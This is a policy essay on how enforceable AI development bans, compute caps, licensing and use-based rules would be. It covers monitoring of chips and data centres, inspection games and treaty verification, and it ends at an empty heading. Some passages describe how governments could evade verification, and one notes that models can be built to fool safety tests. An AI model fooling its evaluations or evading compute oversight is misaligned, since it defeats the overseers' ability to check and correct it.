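# How enforceable are AI bans, capability caps, licensing and use-based rules?

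## What are the four options, and what does it mean to enforce one?

Governments that want to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) have four broad options. They can ban some AI development outright, allow development up to a fixed limit, require developers to get permission from an authority that decides based on test results, or leave development alone and regulate how people use the finished systems. People who favour bans and fixed limits sometimes argue that simple rules are easier to enforce than complicated ones. Whether that is true depends on what enforcers would have to do under each option, and much of that depends on how companies build AI models.

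### How companies train frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Like nearly all current AI, it is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

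An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives text drawn from nearly the whole internet and predicts the next word or word fragment, and the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. This repeats an enormous number of times. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Pretraining used to take about 99 percent of the training computation, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. By mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. Running the finished model to answer a question is a separate activity called inference.

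Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is a total, counted in FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate, counted in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two differ as distance and speed do, but even specialists mix them up. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, attach "per second" to a legal threshold that was a total of 10²⁶ FLOP.

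Ordinary computer processors are far too slow for the job, so developers use specialised chips that carry out thousands of operations at once. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which reaches roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two.

Large training runs need many chips to finish in a practical amount of time. If chips achieve half their peak speed in practice, or 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 63 years, or a thousand of them 23 days. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 20,000 chips nearly four months. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 4,000 chips a little over three weeks. The chips must also exchange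 results constantly, so developers usually put them in one data centre with very fast connections.

This is why people who design AI rules pay so much attention to hardware. In *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) observes that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas large amounts of computing power are scarce and expensive, like enriched uranium. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

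But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore corresponds less and less over time to the ability its drafters had in mind.

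### The four options

A prohibition forbids an activity outright. MIRI's draft agreement is the specimen here. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and to that end it bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP along with research that advances toward superintelligence. The ban could last for decades. (The White House now uses "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* explains, so official American statements about "SI" are rarely about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.)

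A capability cap allows development up to a fixed line. Drafters can define the line as an ability no model may have, or as a proxy such as training compute. Aguirre proposes hard limits on compute and describes how chips could help enforce them. Built-in security features could make a chip stop after a licensed number of operations until its user got new permission, or let it connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would cap the size of a cluster.

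Under licensing with evaluations, a developer may train or release a model only after an authority has assessed test results or a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) and given its approval. In the US Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. President Trump's 2026 executive order on frontier AI also deals with evaluations, but its framework is voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, so developers can stay out of it without breaking any rule.

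Use-based regulation governs what people may do with AI without limiting how capable it may be. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness, and attaches duties to the systems used for them. The same model may be heavily regulated in a bank and barely regulated in a video game.

### Where the options overlap

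These categories overlap. A ban has to define where the forbidden activity begins, and MIRI's draft agreement does this for large training runs with a compute threshold, which makes the ban a low cap. That threshold is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, so the agreement would forbid new runs at a scale developers have already passed. If the threshold were above the largest run to date, most people would call it a cap. The draft also includes a licensing rule, under which runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Its ban on research is the only one of these rules without a numerical threshold.

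Aguirre proposes a similar mixture but starts from prohibition. His hard limits are meant to rule out a runaway to superintelligence, and he asks for definitions of what is forbidden that are "as crisp as possible". He wants strong institutions to manage the powerful general systems that already exist, because he expects many grey areas there.

A law can use a FLOP threshold to ban training runs, require permission for them or impose paperwork on developers, so the threshold alone is little guide to which option the law belongs to. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers above 10²⁶ FLOP to give the state a safety plan and take reasonable care, but it would not have banned training or required a licence.

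Licensing and use-based rules can also overlap with the other options. A licensing authority that refuses every application is in effect enforcing a ban. A use-based law can forbid a particular use entirely, as the AI Act does with some kinds of social scoring, and the Act also places separate duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules to apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute, whatever their models look like. Their proposal determines which companies are covered but not what they must do, so a legislature could combine it with a licensing requirement or something much lighter.

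### What it means to enforce one

From here on, enforceability means how reliably enforcers can find violations of a rule already in force, prove them, and respond in time. A rule can be highly enforceable and still be a bad idea. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, question the wisdom of use-based regulation when they object that it can burden AI development as heavily as rules on models do. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers by Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), likewise treats whether enforcement is feasible separately from whether regulation is the right tool.

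Political feasibility is also a separate question. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but they say the political will does not exist. Neither the United States nor China has committed to limiting superintelligence. On November 19, 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). A day later, he said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). That same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

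Three measures help to compare how enforceable different regulations are, and traffic law shows how they work. Lawyers call a speed limit of 50 km/h a rule, because the law fixes in advance what is forbidden, and a duty to drive carefully a standard, because someone has to judge afterwards whether the driver met it.

The monitoring surface is everything an enforcer must watch to be confident of compliance. For a speed limit, that is the speed of cars on every road it covers, which cameras can record. A rule requiring careful driving adds tailgating, phone use, worn tyres and tired drivers. Curl and Rozenshtein trace seven stages of the AI industry, from chip designers through cloud companies and model developers to end users. The number of people and places an enforcer must watch varies widely with the stage at which a rule applies.

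Judgment required is how much a finding of violation depends on a contestable assessment rather than a countable fact. A radar gun can measure speeding, but whether someone drove carelessly is open to argument. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another. Counting can require judgment too. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, someone has to decide whether the repeated work counts toward the limit.

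Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time from the start of a violation to the point where others can no longer undo the violator's gain. It hardly matters for speeding, because the driver gains only a few minutes and a fine that arrives two weeks later still deters. But a developer who completes a forbidden training run has model weights it can copy and use. If the run takes 100 days and inspectors discover it on day 60, they have 40 days to stop it, which is called the response window. Scher and colleagues stress that once this window closes, controls would have to cover running models as well as training them, which they expect to be more invasive.

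### Enforcing against firms and enforcing against states

All three measures depend on who is enforcing against whom. A government enforcing a rule against a company in its own territory can demand records, send inspectors, levy fines and close a data centre, and the company cannot lawfully refuse. Governments have no such authority over one another. A state that suspects a treaty partner of cheating can inspect only what the partner has agreed to open, and must find out the rest by its own means. If it finds a violation, it can protest, impose sanctions or take stronger action, at its own risk.

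AI rules may need to be enforced against companies and between governments. Aguirre argues that governments would have to stop corporations and would then need agreements to stop themselves, since a developer can generally get around a local ban by moving. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, without wider enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

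China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, they write, and the United States would assume the same of China, so neither would be satisfied with voluntary declarations. Their draft therefore has intelligence agencies and police search for existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. These methods address covert violations but can't prevent a government from breaking the agreement openly. For that case, the draft relies on chip export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting the project.

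The two countries have agreed to much less so far. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation begins, which amounts to a use-based rule between states (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

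## Why would a simpler rule be easier to enforce?

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that stopping AI would be an easier way than regulation to reduce its risks to an acceptable level. Advocates of safety testing often say that stopping AI is too hard, so governments should regulate it instead. By "stopping", Krueger means an international treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips. He sets political obstacles aside because he thinks people should first work out what ought to happen and then pursue it politically. He still considers the rivalry between the United States and China, because it gives each country a reason to cheat once a treaty is in force. In reply to readers, he compared his approach to having a magic wand that makes governments adopt a policy but can't control what anyone does afterwards.

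### Krueger's argument

Krueger imagines an agreement that lets the United States and China keep developing AI in authorised directions. Each country would then have to confirm that the other is not using a significant share of its computing power for anything else.

Enforcement requires knowing where the chips are. Most sit in data centres, which are easy to spot, but a country could siphon off a few chips at a time or build a secret factory. Krueger grants that a ban faces this problem too, but he thinks it gets worse if factories keep producing, partly because better chips make a dangerous amount of computing power easier to hide. If the United States accidentally lost a shipment, China would have to either take its word or treat the loss as a violation, and Krueger fears that such a dispute could quickly escalate to war.

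The same chips can also do both permitted and forbidden work. The two countries could agree on a fixed list of permitted computations, for instance running existing models but training no new ones. Krueger considers this a form of stopping AI but doubts that it goes far enough. People could use existing models to build better tools for those models, making them more capable. Even if the list excluded such work, a user could break a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless.

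If the list has to change as the technology does, the countries need to agree on safety standards. According to Krueger, nobody has tests that can show a model won't "go rogue", and developers can design models to fool any particular test. Each country would also want tests that favour its own models. Requiring every model to pass both countries' tests might not help, since fooling the other side's tests may be easier than writing tests nobody can fool. Krueger argues that the agreement can fail at any provision that needs subjective judgment.

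Finally, authorised AI gives a violator a head start. A government with working chips and a capable model can renounce the treaty and put both to new uses at once. Engineers might build locks into the chips, but Krueger considers these immature and expects governments to find ways around them. Training a more powerful model might take months, fine-tuning an existing one (training it a little further for a new purpose) might take days, and using one in a forbidden way might take seconds. If the chips and factories did not exist, a violator would first have to rebuild them, and other countries would probably have years to negotiate.

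This argument involves all three measures of enforceability. The search for chips concerns the monitoring surface, the disputes over tests concern judgment, and the head start concerns breakout time. However, Krueger's comparison is uneven because it sets a ban that removes the chips against regulation that leaves them in place, and the years of warning come from removing the chips. A ban on training that left every data centre standing would be just as simple to state, but its enforcers would still have to find the chips, check what they were computing and react within months.

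### What his critics dispute

David Manheim (2026), in *Treaties regulations and research can be complements*, largely agrees with Krueger but thinks he has started an unnecessary dispute. Manheim argues that domestic law can deal with fraud, discrimination and liability, where international oversight would be unwieldy, but that ending a race between countries requires treaties. Krueger replied that he does not oppose regulation, but thinks stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly. This reply narrows Krueger's claim to rules that rival states must keep. A government can enforce a domestic rule on hiring software without knowing where another country keeps its chips.

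One reader who favours mandatory safety cases disagreed about enforcement. The reader argued that safety testing keeps commercial AI development in the open, where outsiders can see the results, whereas a pause would leave development to rogue actors and secret projects. Licensing does give companies a reason to come forward, which reduces the number of developers with something to hide, but the licensing authority must still search for those who never apply. A ban can also need a contested definition, even if its text fits in one sentence. A commenter on Manheim's post asked where a ban on research that advances AI would draw the line between forbidden work and general algorithm improvements or computational neuroscience.

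Krueger ends with a list of the positions on international governance he considers coherent, and the list excludes "Stopping AI is too hard, we need to regulate it." A reader objected that people can accept all his claims about enforcement and still prefer regulation, because it preserves benefits that a ban would eliminate. A government might reasonably choose a licensing rule it can enforce moderately well over a ban it can enforce very well, if the ban would prevent the development of new medicines. This is a good objection to the list, but it doesn't refute the claim about enforcement.

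### Who pays for precision, and when

Legal scholars have a similar debate. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) analyses the costs and benefits of making laws more precise. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully, whose content they don't.

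Kaplow (1997) uses water pollution as an example in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and let a court decide later which ones qualify. The rule takes more work to write because someone has to study the substances first. But the standard takes more work to obey and apply, because every factory has to guess what a court will decide and every court has to investigate.

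Whether a rule is cheaper than a standard depends on how often the law applies. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply. After ten cases both have cost 110, and the rule is cheaper from then on. Few companies train frontier models, so savings per case are a weak reason to prefer rules for them. Timing is a stronger reason. A court can take two years to decide whether a factory was careless and still award damages. But if a training run takes 100 days, a two-year argument over whether it was reasonable ends long after the developer has the model. A rule lets governments have most of that argument before training starts.

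*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three ways to decide when airline pilots must retire. The first forbids them to fly after their sixtieth birthday. The second forbids them to fly if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident, and the third uses long tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit is the easiest to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots. The risk standard follows the purpose of the law closely, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would take much more work.

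Diver expects the birthday rule to be cheaper to enforce because pilots will break it less often and officials can settle disputes quickly. But he warns that fit sixty-year-olds will petition for exemptions, and handling the petitions may use up much of the saving. He also expects lawmakers to choose especially clear rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as overfishing or the unsafe transport of chemicals. A covert training run is also easy to conceal, which supports Krueger's preference for clarity.

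Licences usually come with vaguer standards than prohibitions do. Diver argues that this is because licensing officials have to predict future conduct, often in large and complicated matters, whereas a prohibition deals with isolated acts. Driving licences are an exception because officials issue so many of them that case-by-case judgment would cost too much. Clear lines are also harder to negotiate, since a number exposes disagreements that a word like "safe" can hide. Diver therefore expects large bodies whose members have different values to prefer vague wording. Two rival governments might likewise find it easier to sign a promise to develop AI "responsibly" than a limit in FLOP, but then have more trouble enforcing it.

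An exact line also shows people how far they can go. A 59-year-old pilot with failing eyesight still complies with the birthday rule. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²³, load the saved weights and continue in what it calls a new run. Kaplow describes the same problem in tax law, where people devise complicated schemes to get around simple commands. Lawmakers may then need a more complex law, which can even save money if it discourages the schemes. A compute cap would need a provision on linked runs, and probably others later. A judge applying a standard could treat the two runs as one, but would have to defend that decision against the developer's lawyers.

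### Conspicuous lines

A government that accuses another of cheating often has no court to go to, so it matters whether both sides recognise the same limit. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explains how enemies can respect limits they have never negotiated. His example is poison gas, which the main European powers did not use against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have tried to allow gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of those limits might have been fairer, but neither side could count on the other to choose the same one. "No gas" was the only limit that both could arrive at without discussing it.

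Schelling thinks bargaining works the same way. Someone who retreats from demanding 60 percent to demanding 50 can hold firm there, but at 49 the other side will expect further retreat. In the Korean War, the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons held, and he doubts that any limit on the size of nuclear weapons would have been as stable. Each side also has a reason to respect a conspicuous line, because it knows that if it breaks the line, the two may not find another in time to stop the conflict from widening.

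This supports bans over ceilings, with some reservations. Schelling's claim is strongest for tacit agreements and negotiations with limited communication. He thinks conspicuous outcomes still have some influence when people can talk, but negotiators can then also agree on a less obvious limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and write it into a treaty. Violations of an AI ban may also be harder to detect than gas attacks. Soldiers know when someone has used gas on them, but outsiders can't see a training run in a hidden data centre. A conspicuous line makes it easier to agree that a known act is a violation but does little to uncover a secret one.

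AI also offers few conspicuous lines. A ban on all training would draw one, but it would also cover spam filters. Training runs of 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP differ only in degree. Superintelligence sounds different in kind from today's AI, but nobody can say which training run would first produce it.

### Three meanings of "simple"

People may call a rule simple because its text is short, because violations are easy to observe, or because violations are easy to prove. A rule can have any one of these qualities without the others. "Nobody may build superintelligence" is short, but inspectors could miss a secret project, and if they found it they could disagree about whether the system it built was superintelligent. If a law forbids releasing a chatbot without reasonable care, everyone can see the release, but proving carelessness may take months. Under a compute cap, inspectors may not notice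 a hidden training run, but once they have reliable records from the chips they can settle most of the case by arithmetic.

A short rule can add to an enforcer's work. Diver observes that judging "unreasonable risk" may require answering as many questions as his long tables contain, though it seems like a single question. A list of 500 banned chemicals is long, but a laboratory can check a sample against it.

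Krueger cites the engineering maxim "Keep it simple, stupid", but his argument is mostly about how easily violations could be detected and proved. The treaty he wants would probably need a long text that defines AI chips and factory equipment and sets a schedule for dismantling them. If it were easy to enforce, it would be because a running chip factory is hard to hide or explain away.

### When cheating pays

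Game theorists study these problems with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces them to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 on monitoring Cold War arms control. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) notes that Avenhaus and Canty later studied sequences of inspections in which it matters how soon the inspector finds the violation. The version below is far simpler than theirs, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

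A government that complies gains and loses nothing. If it cheats, others catch it in time with probability p, and it loses L. Otherwise it succeeds and gains G. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when

p > G / (G + L).

If G and L are both 10, p must exceed 0.5 to deter cheating. If a government valued winning a race to superintelligence at 100 and L stayed at 10, p would have to exceed about 0.91.

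The chance of catching a violation, p, depends on how many sites inspectors have to watch. Suppose they can check 60 sites while a violation is under way. If a violator could be using any of 100 sites, p is 0.6 and cheating isn't worth the risk. If permitted commercial work puts suitable chips at 150 sites, p falls to 0.4 and cheating becomes worthwhile.

Judgment mainly affects L, because allies may hesitate to impose sanctions when the evidence is open to dispute. If that halves L to 5, p must exceed about 0.67, so even the inspectors who could cover 60 of 100 sites would fail to deter a violation. Disputed evidence can also lead to false alarms. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), it is natural for a model of inspections to include both false alarms and missed violations, since inspectors cannot watch everything. Suppose a compliant government has a 10 percent chance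 of suffering the full penalty anyway. With G and L back at 10, compliance then has an expected loss of 1, which gives the government less reason to comply and means p must exceed 0.55.

Breakout time also affects p, because inspectors must find a violation early enough for governments to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation each month and governments need two months to respond. A 12-month breakout leaves ten months in which to find it, so p is about 0.65. A six-month breakout leaves four months, so p falls to about 0.34. Breakout time matters even if a government renounces a treaty in public, because it still succeeds if it finishes before other governments can respond.

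Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this logic to a pause between a leading AI power and a rival six months behind. The pause becomes harder to enforce over time, even though its text doesn't change, because computing power keeps doubling every six months and a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In his example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.74 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These dates depend on Gan's assumptions about the scenario and are not forecasts.

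Deterrence is also weaker than prevention. A heavy penalty can make up for a small chance of detection: with G at 10 and L at 30, any p above 0.25 is enough to deter cheating. But at a p of 0.3, a government that cheated would still succeed 70 percent of the time. Curl and Rozenshtein list the trade-off between the certainty and severity of penalties among the factors lawmakers should weigh in designing AI rules. A severe penalty only helps if the threat is credible, and a government that misjudges the odds may cheat anyway.

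### What "strictly easier" means

From here on, one option is strictly easier to enforce than another if its enforcers have no more to watch, no more contestable judgments to make and no less time to respond, and it is better on at least one of these three measures.

One clear case in which the simpler of two rules is harder to enforce, on any measure, would disprove the claim that simpler rules are always easier to enforce. "Simpler" here has to refer to the rule's text and structure. If it meant that violations were easy to observe and prove, the claim would be almost true by definition.

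This is a demanding test. If two options each win on a different measure, neither is strictly easier to enforce. A counterexample would not show that simple rules are usually harder to enforce, or that Krueger is wrong about his particular ban, which he prefers partly because it removes the chips. The rules compared must also address the same danger. A ban on AI-written parking tickets would be easy to enforce, but it is not an alternative to licences for frontier models.

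## What has to be watched under each option?

Most proposals to restrain AI development work by controlling chips, so inspectors would have to watch things people can at least try to count: chips, the buildings that house them and the factories that make them. Rules on use cover decisions, conversations and products, which are much harder to count.

### Three jobs for inspectors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that inspectors must control chips wherever someone holds enough of them to break an agreement. Inspectors therefore have to prevent violations at known sites, make sure that new chips go only to those sites, and find hidden capacity, meaning chips or facilities they don't know about that could be used to break the agreement.

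Known sites are the easiest to manage. Inspectors can visit the chips, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator says it did. If they still have doubts, they can have the site switched off.

New chips are also manageable to track, because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production where that was impossible. Smugglers might still divert some chips, which matters more when a small number is enough to break the rules.

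Finding hidden capacity has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this job to fail first as limits get stricter. Inspectors then have to find smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might report them, and there are many more buildings to consider. If inspectors can reliably track new chips, they need to search for chips sold earlier only once, when the agreement starts. The stock of those earlier chips grows for as long as governments wait. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals by job, they found that most attention went to known sites.

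### How small a site can anyone find?

Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip counts from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

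Knowing who owns a chip doesn't mean knowing where it is. Epoch identified the buildings housing just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), which is roughly what 10,000 H100s draw. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. An open-source classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it.

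Electricity records have a similar problem. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, and that 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, and they probably leave out some company-owned and Chinese sites. Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW therefore makes the list of candidates about 8 to 90 times longer. Many ordinary businesses also draw about 0.1 MW around the clock.

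Checking only data centres above 10 MW would be a realistic workload for inspectors. They would have roughly as many sites to cover as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which, according to Scher and colleagues, monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW line rests on a single study with very few small sites. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may be detectable too, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. However, the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025. They judged that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and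 those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

### Stricter limits, smaller sites

Koopmanschap and Barten list the compute thresholds in four proposals: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The last column below adds the number of H100s that would reach the forbidden total in 100 days if each chip sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take about twice as many chips.

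| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval or licence needed above | Cluster size that triggers oversight | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | about 120,000 |
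| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | about 120,000 |

A stricter ban forbids smaller runs, so its enforcers have to find smaller sites. A cluster of 120,000 H100s draws around 120 MW, far above the limit for satellite detection. A cluster just below that limit, with slightly under 10,000 chips, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so it could go undetected for a while without breaking a 10²⁷ cap. Enforcers of a 10²⁴ ban would have to find that cluster much sooner. They would also have to watch for clusters of 120 chips, which draw about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business.

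The proposals with high caps also include lower tiers of regulation. Miotti and colleagues want licences for clusters above about 100 H100s, so enforcing their whole plan would mean searching for sites almost as small as those that matter under MIRI's ban. Missing a small site does less damage under a high cap, because its owner may be training without a licence but is still far below the cap.

MIRI's draft agreement leaves clusters of 16 H100s unwatched. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues therefore think that leaving clusters of this size unwatched is acceptable, and a lower threshold would make the search for clusters still harder. But the draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s would pass that limit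 in about ten weeks, so owners of unwatched clusters could break this ban.

Two trends further reduce the size of the sites that inspectors have to watch. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres, so inspectors can't ignore a building just because it is too small to hold the whole run. Governments would also have to lower any FLOP limit as algorithms improve.

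### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than rely mainly on finding secret data centres, though they think searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, whereas fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips.

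Their low-tech method could start almost immediately. Each government declares the data centres that house its AI chips, and inspectors count the chips and record their owners and locations in a registry. Inspectors then return to check random samples, while cameras and perimeter controls guard against chips being removed between visits. The obstacle is political because governments have to let foreign inspectors in.

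In the high-tech alternative, chips would report their locations by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. Scher and Thiergart expect that making this secure against a determined government will take at least two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. It cites one estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on human inspectors for years.

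MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. The country then has to update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A government that suspects another of hiding a site can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country has 24 hours to grant access. These inspections require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year. Twenty inspections could confirm suspicions that come from whistleblowers or spies, but they are too few to search thousands of buildings.

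Inspectors need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the operator logs every job and inspectors rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Building that data centre could take years, because each side would fear that the other had tampered with the hardware. A simpler approach is to restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

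Two newer designs aim to reduce the need for trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check that it matches. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, also uses network taps and doesn't require a chip that both sides trust. Both designs would help at known sites, but neither can find undeclared ones.

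### Is there anything to inspect?

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, doubts that the nuclear comparison holds at all. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) points out that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and reactors, which governments can detect with satellites, seismic monitoring and air samples. Data centres that train AI differ only in degree from those used for advertising or weather forecasting. Anyone can buy the chips, researchers publish the methods, and people can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin gives the example of a rented cloud cluster, where an outsider can't tell whether it is training a model with 70 billion weights or forecasting the weather. He concludes that governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders but can't control its development worldwide.

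Koonin is right about finished models and small training runs, but his conclusion is too strong for the largest runs. Finishing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days takes about 120,000 chips, which come from one of the most concentrated supply chains in the world. His example is also strange, because a cloud company knows which customer is renting its cluster and already records chip types, hours, power draw and network traffic, partly for billing. Ansari cites classifiers that used such data to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. However, researchers haven't systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, so the evidence is stronger support for domestic enforcement than for a treaty between rivals.

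Koonin ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect, AI as the hardest and biological weapons in between. The data-centre figures suggest that AI's place in this ranking depends on the size of the site. A site with 100,000 chips has a good deal in common with an enrichment plant, while one with 100 chips is about as hard to notice as Koonin fears.

### A ban: chips, factories and people

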